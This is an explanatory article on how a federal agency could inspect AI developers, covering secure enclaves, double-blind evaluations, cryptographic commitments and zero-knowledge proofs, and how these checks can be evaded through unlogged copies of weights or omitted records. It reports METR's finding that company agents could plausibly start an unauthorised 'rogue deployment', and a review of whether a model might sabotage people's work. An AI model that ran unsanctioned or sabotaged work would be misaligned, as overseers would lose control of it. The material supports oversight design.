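| Covering equipment | A reading room with company computers that can't copy, print or send files | Inspectors remember what they read |
| Testing only for banned substances | Yes-or-no answers to agreed questions | Nobody asks about a problem they did not expect |
| Choosing buildings at random | Inspectors pick which days, jobs or employees to examine | A single hidden job is easy to miss |
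| Admitting one inspector to a sensitive area | A split team, in which one person reads training code and another reads access logs | Nobody sees how the pieces fit together |
| Recording vehicles that leave | Recording large transfers of data out of the company's network | Someone can walk out with a portable drive |
| Leaving documents in a locked container at the plant | A sealed copy of the evidence that stays at the company and that neither side can open alone | The company could damage it |

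Yes-or-no answers protect secrets best, but they can withhold data that inspectors need. For chemical inspections, engineers proposed "blinded" instruments that would analyze a sample and display only the banned chemicals in it, hiding any proprietary ones. Critics told OTA that an expert usually has to look at the raw data to judge a doubtful match. They added that the instrument could recognize only chemicals on its list, so it would miss a new kind of weapon that an expert might have spotted.

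An AI inspector could safely ask a yes-or-no question about whether anyone outside the safety team used a certain model before June 10. Such questions would be useless for finding out whether the company had invented a risky new way to train models. Some experts wanted chemical inspections to proceed in stages, ending early if simple checks found nothing and becoming more intrusive if they found something. The same approach would work for AI. Inspectors could start with a count of requests to the model, check dates and account names if the count looked wrong, and read the requests only if they still had no explanation.

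Companies would also want a say in who inspects them. Countries can reject individual chemical weapons inspectors, but a rejection takes effect only after 30 days, so they can't use it to delay a visit. An AI developer could have the same right to reject an inspector, such as one who recently worked for its main competitor. All inspectors would need background checks, and those who read the most sensitive material might need security clearances.

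The reading room's computers should record every file an inspector opens. If a secret leaked later, the company would know who had seen it. The record would also help protect honest inspectors against false accusations. A company breaking the rules might accuse inspectors of spying to scare them off, a danger OTA saw in chemical inspections.

When international inspectors visit American chemical companies, staff from the Commerce and Defense departments escort them and an FBI official watches for espionage, as Brock described. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also advises companies to plan the inspectors' route around sensitive areas. An AI developer inspected by the federal government would lack this help, because nobody on site would have the job of protecting the company's secrets. Congress could appoint neutral technical experts to decide within hours whether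 inspectors needed to see a disputed file.

### What outside reviewers have already seen

AI developers already share some secrets with outsiders. In early 2026, METR, the nonprofit that helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the text a model writes as it works through a problem). The companies also shared non-public information on how they used and monitored AI internally.

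METR concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it very hard to shut down. METR did not need the companies' approval to publish this, although they could redact or anonymize their own non-public information. METR states that, except where noted, nothing it left out because of these redactions was important to its conclusions. A similar statement would be useful in a public inspection report, because readers would learn from someone who has seen the redacted material whether it matters.

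METR acknowledges that any company could have withdrawn before approving the use of its information, without the public necessarily knowing. It also says its need for good relationships with the companies affected how hard it pushed back on redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to the assessment. A federal inspector would not need an invitation to return, so a law could remove most of these pressures by banning undisclosed withdrawals and having the agency decide on redactions.

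METR has also reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. For one on automated research, it saw five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). For another, on whether the model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work, METR (2026) read an unredacted version and found weak reasoning in multiple places. Such a review is more likely to expose a bad argument than a false factual claim, because the reviewers work mostly from what the company tells them.

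Companies can also go without outside review. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report had none, although the trust that helps oversee the company could have requested one. In September, the company declined to let the UK's AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to Ticong's (2026) *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

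### Testing a model that inspectors can't see

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that keeps its memory encrypted, so that even the computer's owner can't read what is inside. Inspectors can use one to test a model without seeing its weights, while the company never sees the test questions. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how this works:

1. One side starts an enclave on a computer whose chips contain secret keys from the manufacturer.
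2. The enclave produces a digital fingerprint of the software it is running and signs it with a key from the chip. Both sides check that this is the software they agreed on.
3. Each side reviews the other's code and approves it. Either can black out proprietary parts, as long as an automatic check shows that those parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data out.
4. The company sends in its model and the inspectors send in their test, both encrypted.
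5. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed result and shuts down, which destroys the temporary key that protected its memory.

The inspectors still have to trust the chip manufacturer and the company that runs the data center not to work together against them. That is usually a reasonable assumption when the inspected company doesn't own the data center, but a weaker one when it does.

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tried the idea in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK institute. GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the real secrets. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, 2024) reports that agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes, including 71 seconds of computing. Everyone was already on the same call, and people spent nearly all of the 28 minutes reviewing and approving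 the work.

The first test with real secrets on both sides came in 2026, and Google DeepMind announced it on August 27 in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). AVERI, an AI auditing institute, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on unpublished questions about weapons, cyberattacks and other dangers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own questions. Neither institute could see the model's weights, and Google could not see their questions or the model's answers, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

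The pilot fell short of the full design in two ways that matter for inspections. First, some of Google's code was proprietary and too hard to replace, so AVERI could not read all of the code or run the automatic check on all of it, a limit AVERI knowingly accepted. Second, Google owned the cloud, and Google's own services signed and checked the report of what software was running. A federal agency should probably insist on an outside data center or an independent check of that report. It could also send a cleared engineer to read the proprietary code in a reading room.

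Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran on a single chip, but the largest models need many. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, has tested a much larger model, the 744-billion-parameter GLM-5.1, in an enclave with eight chips. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) report the results in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, on the blog of Tinfoil, which supplied the enclave and sells such services.

Ordinary use of a model in an enclave was about 5–7% slower than normal, but the slowdown was 33–38% when testers used tools that record the model's internal calculations. Chips normally replay a long series of instructions from a single command, but with these tools each instruction has to cross an encrypted link separately. The tools are slow even without an enclave. On another model in the same tests, a task that normally took 0.45 seconds took 1.57 seconds with the tools and 2.17 seconds with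 both the tools and the enclave. An agency that runs a few tests a year could easily accept these delays.

Security flaws are a bigger concern than speed. The security firm Trail of Bits found 28 problems, eight of them serious, in an enclave system built for WhatsApp (*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, 2026). In one, the system loaded some settings after fingerprinting its software, so an insider could have added malicious code without changing the fingerprint. An AI agency would need experts to look for such flaws before it relied on an enclave, and again after every major update.

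An enclave also doesn't stop a company from loading a weaker version of its model. To catch this, inspectors need to check the model in the enclave against a fingerprint taken earlier from the model that staff or customers use.

### Fixing a record before anyone reads it

A cryptographic commitment is a way to fix a record today without showing it to anyone until later. The company computes:

c = H(r, m)

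Here m is the record, r is a long random number, and H is a public function that turns any input into a short fingerprint. The company gives the fingerprint, c, to the agency and keeps m and r. If inspectors later need the record, the company hands over m and r, and the inspectors recompute the fingerprint. If someone has changed even one character of the record, the result won't match c.

The random number r stops the agency from guessing the record. If the record were just "yes" or "no" and the fingerprint didn't include r, an official could compute the fingerprint of each word and see which one matched. Including r means the official would also have to guess a number that may be 70 digits long.

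A company can commit to a whole log at once by combining the fingerprints of its entries in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on until only one fingerprint is left, which the agency stores. To show later that an entry was in the log, the company reveals the entry and the one fingerprint needed to repeat each round of pairing. A log with a million entries needs only about 20 of these fingerprints, since 2^20 is roughly a million, and the other entries stay secret.

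Chemists at the University of Hamburg built a physical version of this in the early 1990s. Their device took up to 1,200 tiny samples from a production line over a year and stored them on a tape for inspectors to analyze later. OTA noted that a cheater could bypass such equipment by installing a new pipe. Commitments have the same weakness, because they cover only what the company records.

### Proving a calculation without showing it

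A zero-knowledge proof can convince inspectors that a company did a calculation correctly without showing them the data. For example, a company might prove that the training runs in its log used less than 10^26 FLOP in total, without revealing how many runs there were or how large each one was.

The company first commits to the log and agrees with the inspectors on the exact calculation. Its computer then performs the calculation and translates the steps into equations that all hold only if every step is correct. It commits to the values in those equations in a form that spreads any single error across the whole proof. The inspectors' software checks the equations at random points, and the company's computer disguises its answers so that they reveal only whether the equations hold.

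The method is powerful because it spreads the errors. Inspectors who sample ordinary job records will probably miss a single false one. With this method, if each random check has at least a 50% chance of exposing a false proof, the proof has at most a 0.5^40 chance, or about one in a trillion, of surviving 40 independent checks.

Producing a zero-knowledge proof usually takes many times more computing than the calculation itself. The extra computing is manageable for adding up a log, but it is a serious obstacle to proving every step of a training run that already occupies tens of thousands of chips for months. Inspectors could use zero-knowledge proofs for totals, dates and counts, and enclaves to test large models.

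These proofs need less trust than enclaves, because they don't depend on a chip manufacturer keeping its keys secret. But if a company leaves a large training run out of its log, it can still produce a valid proof that its total is below the limit.

### Was this model used before its safety test?

Suppose a company saved the first version of its new model, Juniper, on April 2. It tells the agency that nobody used Juniper for ordinary work before the model's safety test ended on June 10. The inspectors want to check this claim without reading the company's code or its employees' requests to the model.

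The two sides first have to agree on what counts as Juniper. The company probably saved dozens of versions during training and may have made a compressed copy that costs less to run. Even a small change to the weights produces a completely different fingerprint, so a search for the final version would miss employees who used the compressed copy in May. The company should therefore register each version's fingerprint when it creates that version and record which earlier version it came from. The two sides also have to define "use". Requests from the safety team shouldn't count, but an AI agent that used Juniper to write code overnight should, even if no person was involved.

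The inspectors then run a short program in an enclave on the company's access log. The program first checks that the log matches the fingerprints the agency received each day. It then counts the requests to any version of Juniper between April 2 and June 10, leaving out the safety team's accounts, and releases only the total. A total of zero would support the company's claim. If the total were 212, the inspectors would ask for the dates and accounts, and might find that an engineer had been testing whether the servers worked.

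| Evidence | What inspectors learn | What they still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Registered fingerprints | Which versions of Juniper the company declared, and when | That it declared all of them |
| Daily commitments to the log | Nobody changed an entry after that day | That the entries were true and complete at the time |
| Count in an enclave | The number of logged early requests | The chip manufacturer, the host and the list of safety accounts |
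| Zero-knowledge proof of the count | The count follows from the committed log | The list of safety accounts, but not the chip manufacturer |
| Storage records | Whether anyone logged a copy of the weights | That no other copy exists |
| Interviews | Uses that no system logged | Employees' honesty and memory |

A zero would still not prove that nobody used Juniper, because someone could have copied it to machines that don't write to the log. If Juniper's weights take up 2 terabytes, the copy would fit in the memory of 25 chips with 80 gigabytes each. At a company with 100,000 chips, that is 0.025% of the total, too little to notice when inspectors reconcile the company's compute. Even if those 25 chips ran Juniper all the time, inspectors would have to make about 12,000 random checks, each of one chip in one hour, for a 95% chance of finding it.

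People are more likely to reveal that Juniper was used. If a team had relied on it in May, its members would probably have mentioned it in messages, and some of their code might include a note that the model wrote it. Inspectors could have a program search the messages and code for Juniper's internal names and report only the number and dates of matches. They could ask a few engineers separately which model they were using that month. They could also arrive unannounced at a data center, choose some racks themselves and check that each one appears in the inventory and writes to the log.

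If all of this turned up nothing, the inspectors could honestly report only that they had found no early use on any connected machine and no sign of an unconnected one, which would not prove that there had been no early use.
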